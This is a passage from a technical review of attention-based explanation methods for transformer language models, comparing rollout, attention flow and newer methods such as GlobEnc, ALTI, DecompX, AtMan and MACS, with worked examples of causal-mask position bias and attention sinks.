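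Mouratidi and Poesio's results for Llama are hard to interpret because it differs from BERT in several ways. It is a decoder, has about 70 times as many parameters, and learned to predict the next word instead of filling in missing ones. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of size from that of architecture. Size is the less likely explanation, since neither Bensemann and colleagues nor *OASST-ETC Dataset* found that it mattered much. But Bensemann and colleagues tested only models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, none of which were decoders.

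None of these general differences explains why flow did so much worse than the other methods. For normal reading, the correlation was 0.29 lower in Llama than in BERT for raw attention and 0.41 lower for saliency, but 0.85 lower for flow. Mouratidi and Poesio also changed the flow calculation for Llama by using fewer paths and correcting for the advantage early tokens have in a decoder. Flow's failure may therefore reflect how it works in a left-to-right model more than how Llama processes text.

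## Do rollout and flow work for left-to-right models?

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on encoders, but most current language models are decoders. In Llama 3.1-8B, flow had no useful correlation with reading times. One likely problem is the causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. This gives early tokens more routes to the output than late ones, and both methods give higher scores to tokens with more routes.

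### More paths lead to early tokens

In an encoder, the same number of paths leads from the final position to every input token. In a decoder, a path can only stay at the same position or move towards the start of the text, so more paths lead to earlier tokens. From position 3, a two-layer model has three paths to token 1 (through position 1, 2 or 3), two to token 2 and one to token 3. The difference grows quickly with depth and text length. In a 12-layer model that reads 100 tokens, the last position has about 1,000 times as many paths to token 1 as to token 50.

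Suppose a model reads three tokens and has no preferences at all, so each position divides its attention equally among the positions it can attend to. With the usual residual adjustment, every layer has these rows:

| Position | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.667 |

After two layers, rollout from token 3 gives

0.167 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.167 × (0.25, 0.75, 0) + 0.667 × (0.167, 0.167, 0.667) = (0.319, 0.236, 0.444)

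Token 1 now scores higher than token 2, although token 3 gives them the same weight in both layers. More layers make this much worse:

| Layers | Rollout for tokens 1, 2 and 3 | Flow for tokens 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17, 0.17, 0.67 | 0.17, 0.17, 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.32, 0.24, 0.44 | 0.50, 0.33, 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.73, 0.18, 0.09 | 1.00, 0.83, 0.67 |
| 12 | 0.94, 0.05, 0.01 | 1.00, 0.83, 0.67 |

Token 1 can attend only to itself, so any share that reaches position 1 stays there, while positions 2 and 3 pass some of theirs to earlier positions in every layer. With enough layers, token 1 gets nearly everything. Deep rollout also makes the rows similar in an encoder, but if the encoder's attention weights were equal, all words except the one at the final position would get equal scores.

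Flow doesn't collapse onto one token, but its ranking is no better. With six or more layers, the top layer is the bottleneck in this example. A token's score is then the sum of the top layer's weights for its own position and all later ones, because a path down from the top layer can't move to a later position. For token 2, that is 0.167 + 0.667 = 0.83. This sum can only fall from the start of a text to its end, so flow ranks the tokens in reading order regardless of their content.

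This seems to have happened in Qwen3-1.7B, where Jin and colleagues found that the last layer alone determined the flow scores. In a decoder, flow from a word can pass only through last-layer edges to its own position or later ones, so the flow ranking must have followed word order, apart from any ties.

### How far the collapse goes

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that the three-token result is typical of networks that consist only of attention. Softmax gives every permitted position a positive weight. If the learned matrices stay within fixed bounds, these weights are at least some ε > 0 in every layer. Each layer then moves at least a fraction ε of the share held by later positions to token 1, and none of it moves back. Token j's share shrinks at least as fast as (1 − (j − 1)ε)ᵗ, where t is the number of layers.

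Wu and colleagues also studied other masks. If each position can attend only to a window of recent tokens, the collapse is slower but still happens. If the first few tokens form a prefix that every position can attend to, the weight ends up on the prefix as a whole. Many decoders have a built-in bias towards nearby tokens, which counteracts this. At a given depth, the bias can put the highest score in the middle of the text, but adding layers moves that peak back towards the start.

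Their proof leaves out the residual connection. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) added it in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* and found that the outcome depends on how much weight each layer gives to attention rather than the residual connection, summed over all layers. If every layer gives attention one half, as in rollout, this sum grows without limit as layers are added, and the weight still collapses onto token 1. If attention's share shrinks fast enough from layer to layer, the sum stays finite and later tokens keep some weight.

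Real models have a limited number of layers, so it matters more how close rollout gets to this limit. Herasimchyk and colleagues tested ten decoders with 28 to 80 layers, including Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B. They averaged rollout's score for each position over 1,000 texts of 256 tokens and compared the result with average gradient-based saliency. Their measure is how far the scores would have to move, on average, to match the saliency, as a fraction of the text's length. These are the means over three collections of texts:

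| Residual connection in rollout | Distance from saliency |
|---|---|
| Left out | 0.62 |
| Fixed at one half | 0.60 |
| Measured in each layer | 0.09 |

Giving every token the same score never produces a distance above 0.5, so the usual form of rollout was further from the saliency than scores that contain no information. With blank-out as the reference, the distances were similar, at 0.63 for the fixed half and 0.10 for measured shares.

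This comparison tests only whether rollout gets the influence of positions right, because averaging over many texts removes the effects of individual words. Herasimchyk and colleagues also didn't use the raw attention weights. For some models, they kept only the built-in preference for nearby tokens, and for the others, they used weights that take the value vectors into account. With texts of 2,048 tokens, the distance for the fixed half fell to 0.20 or less in three of the ten models, so the collapse is not equally bad in every model.

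Some of the advantage that rollout gives early tokens is real. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, computed gradients in a 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights. Influence on the output was U-shaped, highest for tokens near the start and for the last token. The causal mask favours the early tokens, and the residual connection favours the last one. The U shape was also present in a trained version of the model. Rollout should therefore favour early tokens somewhat, but with a fixed residual share it exaggerates their advantage and loses that of the last token.

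### Attention sinks

Trained decoders also put large weights on the first token within a single layer, a pattern researchers call an attention sink. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) found that in a GPT-2 model, the first token received the largest weight in 53% of all combinations of head and attending position. Attention sinks differ from the effect of counting paths, which appears only when a method combines several layers and would occur even if all permitted weights were equal.

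A sink is weak evidence about the first word itself, because sinks also form in sequences of random tokens. In Llama-2-7B, the attention weight on the first token is low in the initial layers and jumps at around layer 2. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that the first token's vector becomes much longer at the same point.

The causal mask still helps determine where a sink forms. *From Attention to Activation* reports that in a GPT-2 model trained without the mask for the first ten tokens, the fifth token dominated instead of the first. Wu and colleagues argue that the same graph structure produces both effects, since sinks form on all tokens of a shared prefix. But their theorem concerns products of many layers, so it can't by itself explain a large weight in one layer.

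Sinks distort rollout because the first token's value vectors are unusually small, as *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) observed. This token may contribute very little to a head's output even when it receives most of the head's attention weight, but rollout counts the full weight. Suppose tokens 2 and 3 in the example each put 0.8 of their attention on token 1, and token 3 splits the rest equally between token 2 and itself. After two layers, token 1 would have a rollout score of 0.64, even if its value vectors were close to zero.

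Dropping the first token and rescaling the other scores removes the sink's own score, but early tokens keep their advantage. In the 12-layer example with equal weights, token 2 would still score about six times as high as token 3.

It might also discard real information, though researchers disagree about what sinks are for. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks keep a model from mixing its tokens too much. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes two other readings, in which either a head puts its weight on the first token when no token is relevant, or the model stores information there for later. If the model does store information there, part of the first token's score belongs to that information. *BOS Summary* (2026) also cites evidence that sinks hold information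 about the whole input and affect the generated text.

### A correction for flow

Metzger and colleagues noticed flow's position bias in 2022 and proposed a requirement they call positional independence. Under this requirement, if every edge in a decoder's network has the same capacity c, every token should get a score of c. For a model with at least two layers that predicts the fourth token from the first three, plain flow instead gives scores of 3c, 2c and c, because flow to token 1 can use three edges out of the final position, flow to token 2 can use two, and flow to token 3 only one.

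To correct this, Metzger and colleagues divide each score by 1 + (O − (n − m)) − m, where O is the number of tokens, n is the position of the predicted token and m is the position of the token being scored. The m terms cancel, leaving O − n + 1, so the divisor is the same for every token and can't change their ranking. In the example, O = n = 4, so the divisor is 1 and the scores remain 3c, 2c and c.

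Dividing by n − m would meet the requirement if all capacities were equal, since all three scores would become c. Capacities can't be equal in a real decoder, because the first position gives itself a weight of 1 and the second has to split its weight between two tokens. In the six-layer example with equal attention, this divisor would change the flow scores from 1.00, 0.83 and 0.67 to 0.33, 0.42 and 0.67, so tokens 1 and 2 would still have different scores, but in the opposite order.

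The published examples show the bias. In both GPT-2 and DialoGPT, a decoder trained on Reddit conversations, the first token had the highest flow whatever the input was. Flow still changed sensibly between steps. As GPT-2 continued "My name is John, my profession is", flow shifted strongly towards "profession" when the model predicted "doctor". Comparing the same token's scores at different steps may therefore be more informative than ranking the tokens at one step.

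Metzger and colleagues suggest that attending heavily to the first token may have helped DialoGPT because many Reddit comments are very short. That wouldn't explain why GPT-2 shows the same pattern. The causal mask and attention sinks could produce the pattern in both models, but the examples aren't enough to determine how much each contributes.

Flow has also been extended to models with both an encoder and a decoder, such as translation models. Every decoder layer in these models can attend to the encoder's final vectors, so the flow network connects the top of the encoder to every decoder layer. All source words have equally many paths because the encoder has no causal mask. The bias from unequal path counts affects the words the model has already generated, and it also makes their scores hard to compare with those of the source words.

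In one example, a model translated "The pilot lost her suitcase" into German with a word for a male pilot. Metzger and colleagues computed flow for single heads. One head connected "pilot lost her" with the German words for "the pilot", while another focused on the pilot and the suitcase. They concluded that the first head was the one to investigate, but did not test whether changing it would alter the translation.

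### Tests on recent decoders

*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed test of rollout in a large decoder. Llama 3.1-8B answered 350 questions about short passages that contained the answer. The first measure is how well each method ranked the answer's words above the rest of the passage, where 1 is perfect. The second compares the effect of hiding the highest-scoring tokens from the model with that of hiding the lowest-scoring ones, up to 20% of the passage. Higher is better on both.

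| Method | Finding the answer | Effect on the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.113 | -0.006 |
| Rollout | 0.147 | 0.082 |
| AtMan (suppresses attention to tokens) | 0.315 | 0.055 |
| AttnLRP (propagates relevance backwards) | 0.565 | 0.323 |
| MACS (their own method) | 0.601 | 0.315 |

Rollout was barely better than chance at finding the answer. It contained some information about which tokens affected the output, roughly as much as AtMan, but far less than the two best methods.

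MACS uses only attention weights, so the weights themselves are probably not the problem. For each layer, it takes the largest weight that any head gives a token from the position that predicts the next word. It adds a small constant to each of these values, so that one weak layer can't reduce the token's score to almost nothing, and then multiplies them across layers. The only step that accounts for indirect routes spreads the attention given to already generated words evenly over the input, and leaving it out lowered the first score only from 0.601 to 0.600. In this model, then, direct attention was much more useful than rollout's sum over all paths.

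Lan and colleagues attribute rollout's failure to signals that weaken over many layers and vectors that become too similar, which would spread the scores thinly over many tokens. Mathematically, however, the causal mask should concentrate the scores on early tokens. Lan and colleagues did not report how rollout distributed its scores across tokens, so the result fits either explanation. They also did not test single-layer raw attention, so the test can't show whether combining layers made the explanations better or worse.

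Rollout needed a lot of computation and memory in their implementation, which handled full attention matrices. When the model summarised news articles of up to 3,936 tokens, rollout cut its speed from 7.5 to 3.0 tokens per second and ran out of memory on some of the longer articles.

Tests on other decoders gave similar results. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports that rollout trailed by wide margins on three datasets with Qwen2.5 3B. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) included rollout in a comparison on Llama 3.1-8B, and its own method did best on all three datasets. Each of these papers used rollout as a baseline for a new method, so the researchers had little reason to adapt it to decoders. The poor results may not apply to a version of rollout that uses measured residual shares, which Herasimchyk and colleagues tested only on average position profiles.

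For single texts, these tests cover ordinary decoders with up to 8 billion parameters. They leave out much larger models, models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and several newer designs that don't fit rollout's assumptions:

- With gated attention, a head can reduce its output to nothing, although its attention weights still sum to 1.
- Some models replace most attention layers with layers that keep a running summary of the text, so there is no ordinary attention matrix to multiply.
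- Attention residuals replace the simple addition of each layer's input with a learned mixture of earlier layers' outputs.

Outsiders can't run rollout or flow on closed models, because they see only the prompt and the output. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) therefore tested rollout and final-layer attention only on models with public weights, Llama 3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Outsiders can still try to explain a closed model's answer by removing parts of the prompt and seeing what changes.

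## Do methods that use more than attention weights explain better?

On Llama 3.1-8B, MACS did far better than rollout, although both use only attention weights. Both methods use a weight to measure how much one position contributes to another, but the contribution also depends on parts of the model that the weights don't describe. Since 2020, researchers have built several methods that account for those parts.

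### What the weights leave out

Rollout and flow take no account of four things:

- Value vectors can be long or short, and they can point with or against the other vectors in the sum.
- Feed-forward blocks work on one position at a time, but they can strengthen or erase one word's part of a mixed vector.
- Normalisation layers rescale every vector, and their learned scales make some of its numbers count more than others.
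- The model chooses between answers, but the scores are the same for "singular" and "plural".

*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) adds residual paths to this list, but this isn't quite right because rollout includes them at a fixed share.

The size of a value vector can reverse what a weight seems to show. Suppose a head gives "the" a weight of 0.9 and "key" a weight of 0.1:

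| Word | Weight | Value vector | Weight × value | Length | Share of total length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.9 | (0.03, 0.04) | (0.027, 0.036) | 0.045 | 8% |
| key | 0.1 | (3, 4) | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 92% |

"The" has nine times the weight of "key" but contributes almost nothing to the output. Its weight does, however, leave little for "key". If the model could not attend to "the", the softmax would give "key" a weight of 1, and the output vector would be about nine times as long. So removing a token with a near-zero value vector can still change the output, even though the token adds almost none of its own content.

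Feed-forward blocks are harder to handle because they are nonlinear. Suppose one number in a position's vector is 1, made up of 3 from "key" and -2 from "cabinets". If the block sets negative numbers to zero, the 1 stays 1. But passing the two parts through separately gives 3 and 0, which don't add up to 1, so a method that divides the result between the words has to approximate.

### Lengths instead of weights

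Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, replaced each attention weight with the length of the vector it lets through:

score = ‖α f(x)‖

α is the attention weight, and f(x) is the value vector after multiplication by the head's part of the output matrix. A whole layer's score is the length of the sum of the vectors from all heads, so opposite contributions from different heads cancel.

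In BERT-Base, the length of f(x) typically varied by 22% around a head's average, and in one head it ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. Accounting for length matters most for tokens that aren't words, such as SEP. The rank correlation between weight and length was -0.69 for SEP, compared with only -0.06 for ordinary tokens. Large weights on SEP therefore tended to fall on short vectors, and SEP contributed much less than its weights suggest, which is consistent with the results from effective attention.

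Rarer words also had longer value vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), while attention weights were almost unrelated to word frequency (0.06). BERT therefore seems to reduce the influence of common words by giving them shorter value vectors, which a heat map of the weights can't show.

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested a German-to-English translation model against word correspondences marked by people. In the best layer, picking the source word with the largest attention weight gave an error rate of 29.8%, and picking the one with the longest weighted vector gave 25.0%. This is a real improvement, but it concerns single layers and gives little evidence about what determined the translation.

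### Rollout with better matrices

Modarressi and colleagues combined these lengths with rollout. Their method, GlobEnc, has four steps in each layer and one at the end:

1. For each pair of positions, add up the weighted vectors that all heads pass from one to the other.
2. Add each position's earlier vector to its contribution to itself, which accounts for the residual connection.
3. Apply the layer's two normalisations to each contribution, using the spread of the position's whole vector as the common divisor.
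4. Take the length of each resulting vector, which gives one number per pair.
5. Multiply the matrices of all layers, as in rollout.

GlobEnc omits the direct contribution of the feed-forward block because no exact split exists. The table shows how rollout's average Spearman correlation with gradient-based saliency changed as the matrices became more complete. The model is the same BERT-Base that showed how poor a fixed residual share of one half can be:

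| Contents of the matrices | Film reviews | Sentence pairs | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, residual fixed at one half | -0.24 | -0.05 | 0.13 |
| Vector lengths, no residual | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Vector lengths and residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same, with the first normalisation only | -0.21 | -0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same, with both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

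Vector lengths account for most of the gain. But the fourth row shows that a more complete method is not always better. Including the first normalisation without the second made the scores useless, even though the first is part of the model. Modarressi and colleagues found that the two normalisations have a few extreme scales that counteract each other, so a method that includes only one picks up a distortion that the model later undoes.

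These results also support the idea behind rollout, since multiplying matrices across layers can clearly help when the matrices describe the layers well. For film reviews, GlobEnc's matrix for the last layer alone had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.77 for the product of all 12 layers' matrices. The first layer alone had a correlation of -0.47, so the first layer isn't a safe default for explaining a pretrained classifier, at least with this kind of score.

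Length has a weakness of its own, because it ignores direction. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, proposed ALTI, which scores a contribution by how close it is to the final sum. If y is the output of the attention step, including the residual connection and the first normalisation, and T is one position's contribution to it, the score is

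max(0, ‖y‖ − ‖y − T‖)

They divide each row of scores by its total so that the row sums to 1, then multiply the layers' matrices as in rollout. The bars denote the sum of the absolute values, which is less sensitive to a few extreme numbers than Euclidean length is.

Suppose "key" contributes (3, 1) and "cabinets" contributes (-1, 1), so y is (2, 2) and its size is 4. "Key" is at a distance of 2 from y and scores 4 - 2 = 2, while "cabinets" is at a distance of 4 and scores 0. If credit were divided by ordinary (Euclidean) length, "cabinets" would get 31%. ALTI's zero is debatable, because the output would have been (3, 1) without "cabinets". ALTI measures how close a word's contribution is to the output, so a word that changes the output by offsetting another word's contribution can score 0.

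Ferrando and colleagues compared the methods by deletion instead of by agreement with gradients. They removed the highest-scoring 5% to 50% of tokens and measured the average fall in the probability of the predicted class, where a larger fall is better. They also kept only those tokens, in which case a smaller fall is better. These are the results for BERT:

| Method | Film reviews, removed | Film reviews, kept | Verb number, removed | Verb number, kept |
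|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 | 0.270 | 0.108 | 0.292 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.125 | 0.251 | 0.178 |
| Gradient-based saliency | 0.204 | 0.076 | 0.284 | 0.145 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.223 | 0.084 | 0.315 | 0.171 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.044 | 0.372 | 0.088 |

The results in the verb columns are the strongest evidence against rollout, because it did so well on this kind of task in 2020. The model this time was BERT, which is larger and pretrained. Rollout also had the smallest fall after removal in all six combinations of model and dataset that were reported together, including those with RoBERTa and DistilBERT.

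GlobEnc did much better than rollout but slightly worse than gradients, with which it closely agrees. ALTI beat both. Direction seems to be the main reason, because when Ferrando and colleagues ran a version of ALTI that uses ordinary length for its distances, it still caused a fall of 0.300 on film reviews, compared with 0.134 for scores based on the lengths of the same contributions. They also found that adding the second normalisation to ALTI made almost no difference, so perhaps only length-based scores need that part of GlobEnc.

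### Keeping each word's vector separate

GlobEnc and ALTI reduce every layer to a table of positive numbers before they combine layers, so they can't detect contributions that cancel out along different paths. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, avoid this by carrying a separate vector for every input token through the whole model. Leaving out normalisation and the feed-forward block, the update is

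new part of position i from token k = old part + Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(part of position j from token k)

If one path reverses a word's content and another leaves it unchanged, the two vectors partly cancel out, as they do in the model. Rollout instead adds the weights of both paths.

DecompX turns the final vectors into contributions to the prediction itself, so it doesn't need to measure the vectors' length. Modarressi and colleagues report that it consistently did better than earlier gradient-based and vector-based methods on several datasets. But it needs more storage, since a text of 500 tokens requires 500 vectors at every position instead of one.

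*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) addresses the same omission more experimentally. Its method, Value Zeroing, sets a position's value vector to zero in one layer and measures how much the layer's output changes at another position. The feed-forward block runs as usual, so the method doesn't have to divide the block's output between words.

### Explaining one answer rather than another

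Someone who wants to know why the model chose "singular" needs scores that depend on that answer. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, kept rollout's product of matrices but changed what goes into them:

rollout: A = I + average over heads of W

their method: A = I + average over heads of max(0, G × R)

W contains the attention weights. G is the gradient of the chosen answer's score with respect to each weight. R is each weight's relevance, calculated by dividing the chosen answer's score among the inputs of each layer, working backwards through the layers. Both G and R therefore depend on which answer is chosen.

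Suppose that CLS gives "key" and "cabinets" equal attention weights, that their relevances are 0.3 and 0.2, and that their gradients for "singular" are 2 and -1. The products are 0.6 and -0.2, so only "key" keeps a score. For "plural", the gradients have the opposite signs, so only "cabinets" would keep a score if the relevances stayed the same. Rollout would give the two words equal credit for either answer.

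Chefer and colleagues tested this on 50,000 photographs, using an image Transformer with the same general design as BERT. They masked 10% to 90% of the pixels and averaged the model's accuracy across those levels. If a method ranks pixels well, accuracy should fall quickly when the pixels it ranks most relevant are masked first, and slowly when the least relevant are masked first.

| Method | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) |
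|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 24.0 | 45.6 |
| Rollout | 20.1 | 53.1 |
| Gradient-weighted relevance, last layer only | 18.0 | 52.4 |
| Gradient-weighted relevance, all layers | 17.0 | 54.2 |

Rollout is slightly behind here, but it beats the last layer's raw attention. Most of the new method's advantage on the first measure comes from the gradients and relevances, since its last layer alone beats rollout. Rollout can't use class information, whereas the new method's scores improved further, to 16.0 and 55.0, when Chefer and colleagues had it explain the correct class instead of the predicted one.

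They also used BERT on film reviews, where their method was more accurate than rollout at picking out the passages that people had marked as reasons, which is evidence of plausibility. They left attention flow out of the comparison because it was too slow.

### AtMan in 2023

AtMan scores each input token by suppressing attention to it and measuring how much less likely the target answer becomes. To suppress a token, it multiplies the dot products for attention to that token by 0.1 in every head and layer, before the softmax. For images, AtMan suppresses similar patches together, because several of them may show the same object.

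The rule gives a token more attention instead of less when its dot product is negative. A dot product of 3 falls to 0.3, but one of -3 rises to -0.3.

Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *ATMAN*, compared the methods on photographs from OpenImages and on passages from SQuAD, a set of reading questions. Both models were decoders with about 6 billion parameters. The measure, which they call mean average precision, is the percentage of a method's total score that falls inside the part of the input that people had marked. The last row follows from the average size of the marked parts:

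| Method | OpenImages | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 43.6 | 23.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 60.5 | 49.5 |
| Gradient-weighted relevance | 58.3 | 72.7 |
| AtMan | 65.5 | 73.7 |
| Equal scores everywhere | about 56 | about 2 |

On photographs, rollout did worse than scores that contain no information, and AtMan did only somewhat better than such scores. On SQuAD, rollout did far better than equal scores but far worse than the other methods.

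These figures are a weak test of rollout as Abnar and Zuidema designed it, because Deiseroth and colleagues had to adapt it to a decoder. They added the target answer to the prompt and used only the attention from the answer's positions. The heat maps had large false peaks on the last two image patches, which they thought might be due to the causal mask. But repeated multiplication under a causal mask should favour the first tokens, so the adaptation may also have caused the peaks. They didn't test flow because it requires too much computation.

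AtMan's lead, too, was only partly confirmed. When Lan and colleagues compared it with rollout on Llama 3.1-8B in 2025, AtMan was better at finding the answer, and hiding its highest-ranked tokens changed the output slightly more than hiding rollout's. But hiding its lowest-ranked tokens also changed the output more, so AtMan was no better than rollout at separating influential tokens from unimportant ones.

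### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

MACS, the method that Lan and colleagues proposed, is the best argument that extra information isn't always necessary. In each layer, it gives a token

0.8 × (largest weight from any head) + 0.2

and multiplies these numbers over all layers. A token whose largest weights are 0.5 and 0.5 in two layers scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. One with weights of 1.0 and 0.1 scores 1.0 × 0.28 = 0.28, although its average weight is higher. MACS therefore rewards steady attention.

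When the method was changed to average the heads, as rollout does, its score for finding the answer fell only from 0.601 to 0.570. Dropping the constant lowered it to 0.546. Rollout scored 0.147. Head averaging is therefore a minor issue, and rollout's low score more likely comes from summing over all indirect paths with a fixed residual share.

MACS did about as well as AttnLRP without using value vectors or gradients, but the task may have favoured it. The answer was a phrase in the passage, so the model could attend to it directly and copy it. The test also ranked only the passage's tokens, which excluded the first token of the prompt, where attention sinks form. MACS has no obvious protection against sinks, because it gives high scores to tokens with a large weight in every layer.

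Other recent comparisons don't include rollout, but they bear on whether gradients and relevance are worth the effort:

- *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined 60 failures of language models. With AttnLRP's ranking, it took changes to an average of 1.7 tokens to correct a failure, and this worked every time. Plain gradients needed 3.7 tokens and worked in 96.7% of cases.
- *ICE* (2026) tested seven models in six languages and found no consistent winner between attention and gradients. For the model LFM2 on French texts, gradients had a faithfulness score of 73.4% and attention 59.6%. For Qwen on German texts, attention was slightly ahead, with 82.7% to 80.4%.
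- *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) followed influence from the prompt through the tokens a model had already generated. This was more faithful than counting only direct influence in all 40 tests on two datasets, by 11% on average.

The last result suggests that indirect routes are worth tracing when a model reasons in several steps, provided the links have good scores. Indirect routes hardly mattered for MACS, but the questions there needed only short answers.

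*TransUNet-GradCAM* (Asare, Sagoe and colleagues, 2025) compared rollout with Grad-CAM, a gradient-based heat map, as explanations of a model that outlines foot ulcers in photographs. Only 10% of rollout's score fell on the wound, compared with 87% of Grad-CAM's. But rollout did better in a test that removed and restored the highest-scoring pixels, with -0.069 against Grad-CAM's -0.116 on 200 images (p = 0.038).

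The score is insertion minus deletion, so a random pixel order should score about zero. Both methods scored below zero, which suggests that neither ranked the pixels well, although Asare and colleagues read values closer to zero as more faithful. It is also unclear how much rollout could explain in this model, because a version they trained without its Transformer layers outlined wounds just as accurately.

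### When attention alone is enough

Attention-only methods need one ordinary run of the model and no gradients. According to Deiseroth and colleagues, backpropagation takes almost twice as much memory as an ordinary run, which can rule it out for a large model. This advantage is real but easy to lose. When Llama 3.1-8B summarised news articles, Lan and colleagues measured these average memory peaks:

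| Method | Memory |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 16.1 GB |
| MACS | 18.0 GB |
| AttnLRP | 24.1 GB |
| Rollout | 42.6 GB |

Rollout used the most memory on average, even though the average excludes the articles on which it failed. Much of this memory use is probably avoidable. For an article of 3,936 tokens, the attention weights of all 32 heads in all 32 layers take up about 32 GB at two bytes each. Averaging the heads as soon as each layer finishes would reduce this to about 1 GB.

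GlobEnc and ALTI don't need gradients either, so the amount of computation is also no reason to prefer rollout to them. They do need the value vectors and the learned matrices. You can still use rollout when someone has saved only the attention weights, or when a program doesn't give access to anything else.

The better reason to use attention alone is that some questions aren't about a particular answer. An engineer may want to know which positions a head connects, whether further training has changed where attention goes, or whether separator tokens receive most of the weight. A model that turns texts into vectors for a search engine has no answer like "singular" or "plural" to explain. For such questions, it is an advantage that the scores describe routing and don't depend on which output is being considered.

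Attention flow, attention rollout and raw attention weights are a poor choice for explaining a decision to the person it affects, or for checking whether a classifier relied on a clue it should not use. Both uses need scores for the specific answer, such as gradient-weighted relevance or DecompX, and a deletion test to check those scores. For a text of a few dozen words, blanking out words may be enough on its own.
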